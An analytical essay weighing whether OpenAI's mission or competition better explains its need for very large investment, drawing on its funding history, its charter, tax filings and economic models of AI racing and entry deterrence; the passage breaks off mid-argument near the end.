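# Does OpenAI's mission or its competitive position better explain its need for very large investment?

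## The mission, the company and the money it has raised

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in 2022. Its stated mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can act largely on its own and do most work of economic value better than people can. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products and no revenue. By the spring of 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and investors had promised OpenAI $122 billion in a single funding round. OpenAI says it needs such sums for its mission. It also competes for customers with Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and people disagree about whether the mission or this competition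 better explains its need for so much investment.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI announced this arrangement on 28 October 2025, and the two bodies have the same mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights, which let it alone appoint the Group's directors and replace them at any time. It held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Mostly the same people oversee both bodies. Under the October 2025 plan, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, and a second was due to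 leave the Group's board within a year.

The Foundation, the nonprofit responsible for the mission, also gains financially as the company's value rises. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

### What the figures in a funding round mean

Suppose investors agree that a company is worth $80 million before they invest, which is its pre-money valuation. They promise to invest $20 million, making its post-money valuation $100 million. Once they have paid, they own a fifth of the company.

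If investors promise a company $20 million, that sum is committed capital. They might pay $12 million at once and the other $8 million only if the company launches its product. Newspapers will report a $20 million round, but the company has only $12 million to spend until the launch.

Over the next year customers pay the company $10 million and running the business costs $25 million, so its operating loss is $15 million. Cash burn, also called negative free cash flow, is the cash a company uses beyond what it takes in, and it can be quite different from the operating loss. Suppose the company buys servers for $9 million that will last three years. Its accountants include only $3 million of that in the first year's costs, but the company pays the full $9 million that year. Cash burn for the year is then $21 million, and the investors' first $12 million lasts about seven months. Cash burn can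 also be smaller than the loss, because some costs, such as paying staff partly in shares, don't use any cash.

On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. More investors joined in the following weeks, and on 31 March *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the final figures of $122 billion in committed capital and a post-money valuation of $852 billion. By the same arithmetic, the new investors together stood to own about 14% of the company.

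Amazon committed $50 billion of the $122 billion total, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without the conditional part, the round would be $87 billion, which would still be more than twice the size of any earlier one.

### From donations to a trillion-dollar valuation

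In its first years OpenAI relied on donations. It received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk, as well as cloud computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The founders thought at the time that progress would come from top researchers' ideas and that large computing clusters mattered less. They changed their minds when it became clear that the most advanced systems would keep using more compute, the computing capacity needed to train AI models and run them for users. OpenAI says it estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion. That year it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors in return for a capped share of profits.

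The October 2024 and March 2025 figures below come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The figures for earlier years and for March 2026 come from OpenAI's posts.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | About $137 million, in donations | None (nonprofit) | Donors, including Elon Musk |
| 2019 | Over $100 million | – | First investors in the for-profit subsidiary |
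| 2019 | $1 billion | – | Microsoft |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money | – |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion post-money | – |
| March 2026 | $122 billion committed | $852 billion post-money | Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion), SoftBank ($30 billion) |
| September 2026, still open in early December | $30 billion sought at first, later about $20 billion; about $11 billion secured in a first close | $1.25 trillion pre-money | MGX, SoftBank |

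The table leaves out further money that Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2024. The March 2026 round was about twelve times OpenAI's 2019 estimate of what building AGI would cost, and roughly 890 times all the cash donors had given.

The current round has gone less smoothly. At the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money (Bloomberg's *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), published in The Straits Times). Some investors objected to the price. By late October, OpenAI had come down to $1.25 trillion, with the American firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the talks (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Then AI stocks fell and some investors reduced their commitments. On 30 October, OpenAI's deadline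 for investors to commit, the Financial Times reported that the company had lowered its target to about $20 billion (cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

On 6 November OpenAI closed the first part of the round, raising $11 billion from investors including SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, reports that OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg and the Financial Times report $1.4 trillion. The lower figure is better supported because the Financial Times had seen documents from the fundraising.

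Reports also differ on how much has come in. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a social media post that attributed a figure of $15 billion to CNBC. At the start of December, the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), and OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The $15 billion may include promises made after the first close. The $11 billion is the safer number because it comes from two separate reports, the later of which is three weeks newer than the post. As of early December, there was no sign of a final close.

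OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The $11 billion from the first close would not cover one such quarter, though cash burn may have been higher or lower than the operating loss.

### Two explanations, and four questions about need

The mission explanation is that OpenAI cannot carry out its stated mission with less money, and the competitive explanation is that it needs the money to gain or keep a lead over rival AI companies.

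One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine OpenAI without its rivals, and then without its mission. If OpenAI would still need about as much investment with its mission but no rivals, the mission is enough to explain the sum. If an ordinary company with the same products and rivals would also need about as much, competition is enough to explain it.

OpenAI's mission and its competitive position can both explain its need for investment. A large model costs the same to train whatever the company's motives, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of people has to pay for the computers either way. The two explanations can also be connected. If OpenAI believes that AGI will benefit humanity only if OpenAI is among the first to build it, then the mission is its reason for competing, and its rivals' spending determines how much money it needs to compete. OpenAI gives both kinds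 of reason. When it announced the $122 billion, it described its growth as both "commercial scale" and "mission scale", called access to compute a strategic advantage, and said the funding would let it "continue to lead".

A good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "need", which covers four questions:

- Why does OpenAI need outside capital at all?
- Why does it need this much?
- Why does it need the money now?
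- Why does it take the money from investors who seek a profit?

The need for outside capital is the easiest of these to explain. OpenAI's revenue in March 2026 was about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Dina notes that in February the company had told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Unless its revenue grows several times over, it will need outside capital to pay for part of that. But any organisation with the same plan, even a charity, would face the same shortfall, so the shortfall alone doesn't support one explanation over the other.

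The amount OpenAI needs is better evidence of which explanation is right. If the mission determines it, the amount should depend on the cost of building AGI and spreading its benefits, and it should fall if training models becomes cheaper. If competition does, it should depend on the budgets of other frontier labs, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. Cheaper training might then save OpenAI nothing, because its rivals could use the same method and spend their savings on still larger models. In practice the two explanations are hard to separate, since nobody knows what AGI costs and OpenAI's 2019 estimate proved far too low.

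Not all the explanations for the timing of the current round involve need. OpenAI has put off its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, and people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the new money was to serve as a bridge in its place. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave safety as the reason for the delay. The Straits Times quotes him as wanting to adjust to a new level of AI capability "without the pressure of being a newly public company". That explains why OpenAI did not raise the money on the stock market, but not why it wanted the money in the autumn of 2026. According to a Reuters report that Dina relays, OpenAI hoped to close the round before Anthropic's own IPO because the two companies draw on similar investors. This motive is more competitive, but the rivalry is over capital rather than models or customers, although a lab that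 falls behind in raising capital may soon fall behind in the others. Anthropic went public in November, while OpenAI's round was still unfinished.

A company may also raise money simply because investors are offering it. One person told Bloomberg that investors were driving the demand for the round, and CNBC reported that OpenAI's pitch described it as "opportunistic". If that was so in September, the round was at first better evidence of investors' enthusiasm than of OpenAI's needs. This explanation fits the following weeks less well, because a company that is only taking advantage of good terms can withdraw when they get worse, and OpenAI instead accepted a lower price, a smaller target and a longer wait. That suggests it wanted the money, though it may also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a failed round shortly before an IPO.

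Large undertakings can raise money from donors, governments and banks as well as from profit-seeking investors. OpenAI tried donors first and concluded that it needed far more than they would give. It also has a bank credit facility of about $4.7 billion, which it had not drawn on at the end of March 2026. Shareholders have supplied nearly all the rest of its money, and they expect their shares to gain in value. OpenAI therefore has to offer them a business large enough to repay them, and they can attach conditions, as Amazon did.

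They have also affected the company's structure. Under the 2019 arrangement, OpenAI capped what investors could earn and intended the remaining profit for the nonprofit. By December 2024, it was arguing that investors would not provide as much capital as it now needed without conventional shares. The 2025 restructuring gave them those shares and removed the cap. Apart from its warrant, the Foundation now gains from the company's growth on the same terms as every other shareholder.

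## Whether an organisation that means its mission would still compete

Even an organisation with no interest in profit might compete for capital. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Someone may build AGI soon, whatever any one organisation does.
2. Who builds it affects how well it goes for everyone else.
3. Only frontier labs have much influence over it.
4. Staying at the frontier costs whatever rivals make it cost.

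If all four claims are true, an organisation that sincerely wants AGI to benefit humanity has to raise enough money to keep up with its rivals' spending. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, already contains the claim about the frontier.

### Whether someone will build AGI soon anyway

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. As evidence of the pace, he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Anthropic raises money on the strength of such forecasts, which is a reason to discount the date but not the progress already made.

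The premise also requires AGI to arrive whether or not the organisation takes part. That is less certain, because AGI comes sooner if several companies hurry to build it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months if a common rule limited the share of compute they put into research. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither figure is a prediction. But the comparison shows how the race could be part of the reason AGI is near.

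A lab can't undo much of this by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, when a single lab adopts the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The premise is therefore fairly safe when one lab decides by itself, but much weaker when all the labs decide together.

### "Better us than them"

Whoever builds AGI would choose which precautions to take, who could use the system and who would share in the profits. Amodei adds that democracies have to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring against AI accidents, recommends treating the leading labs as basically rational actors who believe that winning the race means deciding humanity's fate. An organisation that believed this would want to win even if there were no money in it.

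Every competitor can argue "better us than them". OpenAI's founders did not want Google to build AGI first. Google's managers could say the same about OpenAI, and Anthropic's about both. They could all be sincere, even though they can't all be the safest choice. The argument may therefore explain why a lab competes without giving an outsider any reason to prefer that lab. To give such a reason, the lab would have to point to something its rivals lack, such as a promise it can't easily break or a record of accepting losses for the sake of safety.

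Competition may also erode such differences. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said at a 2026 event transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* that even companies led by people of goodwill have to do what the others do or disappear. If he is right, the race makes competitors behave alike, so who wins matters less than the premise assumes.

### Influence without a frontier model

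OpenAI could also pursue its mission by helping others or by campaigning for better rules. In *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against an earlier plan to restructure OpenAI, legal scholars, AI experts and former employees argue that building AGI is only a means to the mission. They quote Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". But they accept that building AGI directly advances the mission, since no one is better placed to make it safe than the organisation building it. They object to putting the race before the mission, not to OpenAI being at the frontier.

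Bengio's work is an example of influence from outside. Bengio (2025) explains in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that his research group studies AI safety using leading models that other developers have released openly. This costs far less than training such models, but it leaves the group dependent on what companies choose to release, and Bengio warns that open release becomes dangerous as models grow more capable. Outsiders can find flaws in a model, but they can't decide what the developer trains next or when to launch it.

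Companies at the frontier do get a say in AI policy. Six AI and chip companies, OpenAI among them, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Their involvement has not yet produced a rule that would let a worried lab slow down.

The premise also supports less spending than it may seem to. A lab slightly behind the leader can still study the newest kinds of model, attract good researchers and sign agreements with governments. A lab can be "at the frontier" without being first, but OpenAI said its $122 billion round would let it "continue to lead". To justify paying for the lead, OpenAI would have to believe that a close second would have little influence once someone else has AGI. That could be true if the first AGI quickly improves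 itself or gives its owner a decisive advantage, but second place would probably be enough if progress is more gradual.

### What sets the price of staying

Labs watch each other closely. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines 30 frontier model releases. Eight came from Anthropic, the leading developer in the sample, whose median release came one week after a rival's. In the study's model of release decisions, a firm whose rivals keep pace with it does better by jumping ahead or falling back than by staying level, so each firm has a reason to move before the others do.

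This is good evidence that rivals affect the timing of releases, though with so many launches some would fall close together by chance. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because a lab might finish a model on its own schedule and hold it back until a competitor launches one. Rivals' spending also can't be the only thing that determines how much a lab must spend, because training a model to a given level of capability takes a certain amount of compute even without competitors.

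### Racing and the time left for safety

A sincere organisation has to ask whether joining the race makes a good outcome less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racers overestimate what they would gain by winning, give up safety for speed, and make their opponents more likely to race. If so, staying out can be the better choice even for a purely self-interested party. According to the paper, supporters of racing instead see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

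*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how concern about who wins can make everyone less careful. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

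A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and that all of them have the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(e*n*), or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains. With μ = 1, it comes to:

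| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

More information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1, knowing each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because the stronger team cuts its precautions when it sees that the other is close behind.

Enmity, e, measures how strongly a team prefers to build AGI itself rather than have a rival build it. A team might have a high e because it wants the profits or because it fears what its rival would do with AGI. Both motives have the same effect in the model, so reckless racing doesn't show that a lab's mission is insincere. However, the model doesn't cover capital, since teams can't buy capability in it.

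Companies can also end up racing when all of them would rather stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models two firms whose work raises their profits but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

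Suppose, using invented numbers, that another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster. The firm would continue whatever its rival did. If the risk were 4%, the firm would prefer to stop, but only if its rival also stopped. If the rival continued, the risk of disaster would remain and the firm would lose customers to it.

If each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If the delay is long enough, both may continue until disaster, and if they have little trust in each other's rationality, they always do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the fear of coming second can keep players racing however large the catastrophe would be.

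Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from the wish to be first. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the labs race and 4.1% when they all keep to the common pace. The gap arises because the labs are competing for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Averaged over the order in which the model removes these two causes, the competition accounts for 65% of the gap. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the competition accounts for 44%.

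These percentages depend on how strong Gan assumed the contest to be. Nobody has measured how strongly labs respond to the prize, so Gan chose the strength that would make them put half their compute into research. The "contest" therefore covers any reason for wanting to arrive first. Gan calls the prize commercial, but a sincere fear of rivals would fit the calculation equally well.

Together, the models support a limited version of the original argument. A lab that means its mission may have good reason to keep up with its rivals while they continue. But it should also want an enforceable way for everyone to slow down, and be willing to lose its lead to get one.

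### Why a nonprofit would turn to investors

A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it may not distribute that profit to owners. According to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the leading economic explanation for this form is contract failure, a theory the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published in 1980. For example, a donor who pays for medicine in a distant country can't check whether it arrives. The owner of an ordinary company could send less and keep the difference, but the managers of a nonprofit have less to gain from cheating, so the donor has more reason to trust them.

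Whether an organisation "benefits all of humanity" is even harder to check than whether it delivered medicine, so the theory offers a reason why people who meant this mission would choose a nonprofit. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes this theory. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies, and objects to comparing the two by how much their managers would personally gain from cheating.

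The ban on distributing profits may bring trust, but it makes capital harder to raise. An organisation that can't offer investors a share of its profits must depend on donations, loans and its own earnings. Those may be enough for an honest nonprofit whose mission costs little, but one whose mission costs billions may have to give up part of the guarantee that made it trustworthy. This helps to explain why OpenAI takes money from profit-seeking investors, but not why it needs so much.

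Other nonprofits have also turned to commercial activity. A chapter in *To Profit or Not to Profit* (1998), edited by the economist Burton Weisbrod, compares two explanations. Nonprofits may turn to business only when they can't get enough donations and subsidies, or they may do so when new opportunities to make money appear. The chapter's author had favoured the first explanation, but reconsidered because commercial activity had grown most where legal or institutional limits on sales had been lifted.

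OpenAI's history offers some evidence for both explanations. Donations to OpenAI had fallen far short of its plans by 2019, before it had a popular product. Its largest funding round came five months after it removed the cap on investors' profits. The order of events does not show whether removing the cap opened an opportunity that OpenAI then took, or whether OpenAI removed the cap because its needs had already grown.

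Weisbrod thinks an organisation's sources of money affect how it behaves. In *The Pitfalls of Profits*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, he cites a 1984 study in which for-profit nursing homes gave patients more than four times as many sedatives as church-run homes, although the patients were about equally ill on arrival. Sedated patients cost less to look after. Nonprofits and companies do not always differ so much. Nonprofit hospitals, for example, provide only slightly more free care than for-profit ones. Competition seems to narrow the difference further, since nonprofit hospitals that faced more of it were more likely to pay their chief executives through bonuses, as companies do.

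According to another chapter of *To Profit or Not to Profit*, nonprofits and companies can be expected to make different commercial decisions if their goals, opportunities or incentives differ. Since the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI has been able to sell ordinary shares like any other company, so its opportunities are now much closer to those of its rivals. If it still makes different choices than they do, its goals become a more likely reason.

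### Building capacity to keep rivals out

Companies sometimes build more than they need to discourage competitors. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, analyses how an established firm can use its decisions to influence what a possible rival expects if it enters the market. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* describe a version with three stages. The established firm builds capacity that it can't get rid of, the rival decides whether to enter, and then either the two firms compete or the established firm has the market to itself.

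Suppose each unit of capacity costs $6 to build and $4 to run, and that after a rival enters, selling one more unit would bring in $7. A firm that had already built the capacity would sell that unit, because it would spend only $4 more, while a firm that still had to build would not, because the unit would cost it $10. The rival can work this out before entering, so it expects tougher competition from a firm that has already built.

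Building extra capacity does not always keep a rival out. Some rivals would lose money even if the established firm built nothing extra, so it has no need to deter them. Others would make money against any amount of capacity the firm could credibly use. Extra capacity makes sense only against rivals between these extremes, and only if keeping them out is worth more than the capacity costs. In the standard model, the firm uses all the capacity it builds, including any it built to deter a rival, so full data centres would not prove that a lab built them only to meet demand.

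*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It predicts that companies that have already paid for large fleets of chips will charge more than their running costs but little enough to discourage newcomers. This could work against a small startup, but is less likely to work for OpenAI against Google or Meta, which are already in the market and have large businesses to pay for their own chips. Capacity also deters rivals less if a lab rents it and can cancel, or if the chips soon become outdated.

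### A toy model of the amount

In a toy model of the two explanations, if the mission costs a fixed sum T, OpenAI needs T whatever its rivals do. If competition sets the amount, OpenAI needs *s* × R, where R is the leading rival's spending and *s* is the fraction of R that OpenAI must spend to stay competitive.

Suppose T is $100 billion, R is $125 billion and *s* is 0.8. These invented numbers make the need $100 billion in both cases. The last column of the table is for a sincere organisation that accepts the argument about the frontier. Such an organisation has to pay the full cost of AGI and also keep up with its rivals, so it needs whichever sum is larger.

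| Leading rival's spending (R) | Mission with a fixed cost (T) | Competition alone (*s* × R) | Mission that requires a place at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves to $62.5 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Stays at $125 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Doubles to $250 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |

The amount OpenAI has to raise from investors can change faster than its total need. If OpenAI earned enough to cover $40 billion of these costs, it would have to raise the other $60 billion. If R then doubled and competition set the need, it would have to raise $160 billion, more than two and a half times as much.

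When rivals spend more, an organisation that means its mission behaves like an ordinary competitor. The two differ when rivals spend less, because the ordinary competitor can then halve its budget while the sincere organisation still has to pay for AGI. Rivals' budgets have mostly been rising, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

The two explanations are harder to tell apart when the technical cost of AGI rises. Suppose engineers discover that AGI will take twice as much compute as they thought, so that T doubles to $200 billion. Every lab learns this, and the leading rival doubles its spending to $250 billion. An outsider sees OpenAI and its rival double their budgets together, as they would if they were competing, even though neither was responding to the other.

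*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* illustrates how fast this could happen with a scenario that starts with a $1.5 billion training run in 2026. Each year, the number of operations in a run grows by a factor of 2.5, while the cost of each operation falls by 25%, or by only 10% during a shortage of memory chips. At those rates, a run in 2030 would cost about $19 billion, or about $38 billion if the shortage lasted throughout. All frontier labs could face this increase at once. The increase isn't purely technical, though, because labs choose how much to expand their runs, and may do so to beat their rivals.

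Separating the two causes requires a change that affects only one of them. A rival might gain a large sum of money while the cost of AGI stayed the same, or a new method might cut T to $50 billion while rivals kept spending as before. In the second case, an organisation pursuing a fixed-cost mission would need $50 billion, while one trying to keep up with rivals would still need $100 billion.

### Why a large raise is weak evidence

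Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why a huge funding round does little to settle the question. Evidence supports one explanation over the other only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. All the probabilities below are invented.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a fixed mission cost sets OpenAI's need and a 50% chance that competition does. Both explanations imply that OpenAI needs a great deal of money, so this person gives each a 90% chance of producing a round of more than $100 billion. After the round, the probability of the competitive explanation is:

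(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

The person has learned nothing about the round's cause from its enormous size. Someone who began 70% confident in the mission explanation would also stay at 70%. If the round were slightly less likely under the mission explanation, say 80%, the first person's confidence in the competitive explanation would rise only to about 53%.

Suppose a rival receives an unexpected $50 billion, technical costs stay the same, and OpenAI soon raises its own target. If this has a 60% chance of happening when competition sets the need and a 20% chance when a fixed cost does, the probability of the competitive explanation rises from 50% to 75%. This much smaller event would change this person's estimate more than the record round did. But it would show only that rivals affect the amount, because a sincere organisation that believed it had to stay at the frontier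 would react in the same way.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Judging OpenAI's motive as well as its budget requires looking at situations where keeping up with rivals and serving the mission call for different actions. One example is in the Charter, where OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI.

| Observation | Mission with a fixed cost | Mission that requires a place at the frontier | Competition alone |
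|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals double their spending while technical costs stay the same | Need stays the same | Need rises | Need rises |
| Rivals halve their spending | Need stays the same | Need falls, but not below the cost of AGI | Need falls with rivals' spending |
| Training becomes cheaper and rivals keep their budgets | Need falls | Need changes little | Need changes little |
| A rival plans a large fundraising of its own | No reason to change the timing | May hurry to raise money first | May hurry to raise money first |
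| Governments offer an enforceable limit on every lab's speed | Supports it | Supports it, even if it loses its lead | Supports it only if the limit protects its position |
| A careful rival comes close to building AGI first | Helps the rival | Helps the rival | Raises more money to catch up |
| A safety measure would cost revenue | Accepts the loss if it can still pay for AGI | Accepts the loss unless it would drop out of the frontier | Avoids the loss unless safety helps sales |

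## What OpenAI has said the money is for

OpenAI's public texts show which reasons it has given for needing money, and when those reasons changed. They are weaker evidence of its motives, because OpenAI wrote each one for particular readers. Charity regulators want to know that a deal serves the mission, and investors want to know that the company is ahead. OpenAI would have good reason to reassure both groups whether it cared most about the mission or about winning. Cases where OpenAI explains the same decision differently to different readers are more informative.

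### "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"

Tax-exempt American nonprofits file a public annual return, Form 990, in which they briefly describe their mission. Willison (2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and notes that the tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption.

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its mission |
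|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To advance "digital intelligence" in the way that seems best for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI also wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and share its plans openly as part of a larger community |
| 2018 and 2019 | The same, without the sentence about openness and community |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
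| 2021 | To build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity, still "unconstrained". OpenAI now aims to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 and 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still "unconstrained" |
| 2024 | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

In its earliest answers, OpenAI gave no reason for needing large sums and treated its independence from investors as an advantage. OpenAI (2017) used almost the same words in papers it filed in California. Altman was blunter that year, saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", according to Not For Private Gain (2025), the campaign behind the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI did not mention rivals either, and described other developers only as a community to share plans with.

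In 2019, OpenAI's new subsidiary first took money from investors who hoped for a profit, but OpenAI did not drop the phrase about financial return until its form for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025. The phrase still had some basis after 2019, because OpenAI had warned those investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. The date of the deletion is therefore weak evidence of when OpenAI's need for money changed.

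OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* also covers only the nonprofit, which received $4,433 in contributions and had one employee in 2024. The business raised $6.6 billion that year.

### From "substantial resources" to $10 billion

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, contains one sentence about money. In it, OpenAI says it expects to need "to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could get in the way of broad benefit. OpenAI gave no figure and did not link the resources to rivals.

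Under the heading "Technical leadership", the Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough. Staying at the cutting edge means keeping up with rivals, so OpenAI's costs depend on their spending even if it is sincere about its mission.

Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It therefore promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that it would typically do this once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

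The promise matters here because it describes a situation in which OpenAI would no longer need money to compete. It also limits the principle about the cutting edge. OpenAI should generally keep up with its rivals, but stop competing with a careful one that is about to succeed. Since OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was careful enough, it could follow the Charter's wording and still never stop competing.

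In July 2019, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment, it gave the simpler reason that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It added that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean "changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its technology instead.

In its December 2024 post, OpenAI recalled that by 2020, to raise more capital, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product. On this account, OpenAI built the business partly to attract investment, rather than seeking investment to expand a business.

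The estimate that AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion also dates from 2019. OpenAI said the money was for compute and talent, and gave no breakdown. This is the clearest example in these texts of the mission explanation with a fixed cost, since OpenAI named a sum for reaching a goal and did not mention rivals. However, OpenAI was recalling the estimate five years later, in a post arguing that it had outgrown its old structure, and a low early estimate helped that argument. "On the order of" could also mean several billion dollars or a few tens of billions.

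### What "major companies are now investing"

In the same December 2024 post, OpenAI pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that "major companies are now investing into AI development", and said these sums "show what it will really take for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission". It concluded that it once again had to raise more capital than it had imagined. The post contains no new estimate of the cost of AGI.

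OpenAI could mean that other companies' budgets show roughly what the technical work costs. In that case the mission has a cost of its own, and rivals' spending only helps OpenAI to estimate it. Or OpenAI could mean that those budgets raise its costs, because it has to match them to keep its competitive position. Companies bidding for the same scarce resources also drive up the price for each other.

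The comparison is weak evidence of a technical cost. Large companies spend their AI budgets on serving customers and defending older products as well as on reaching AGI. They may also be spending in response to OpenAI. In the same post, OpenAI credits its own progress with helping to create "vibrant competition", so it can't treat all of its competitors' spending as an independent measure of what the mission costs.

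OpenAI also wrote that it had learned to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". In 2019 it had estimated what it would take to build AGI, after which the spending could, in principle, end. A continuous objective has no such end point, so no later sum could be more than the mission requires, which makes the mission explanation harder to test.

Five months later OpenAI wrote to California's attorney general, who had power over its plans. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned the attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), signed by two outside lawyers, defends the planned restructuring mainly by pointing to competition. It says OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary because, without more capital for compute and talent, the company "would be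 overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises" that had no commitment to safe and beneficial AI.

They argued that the same problem had since grown worse, and gave three examples:

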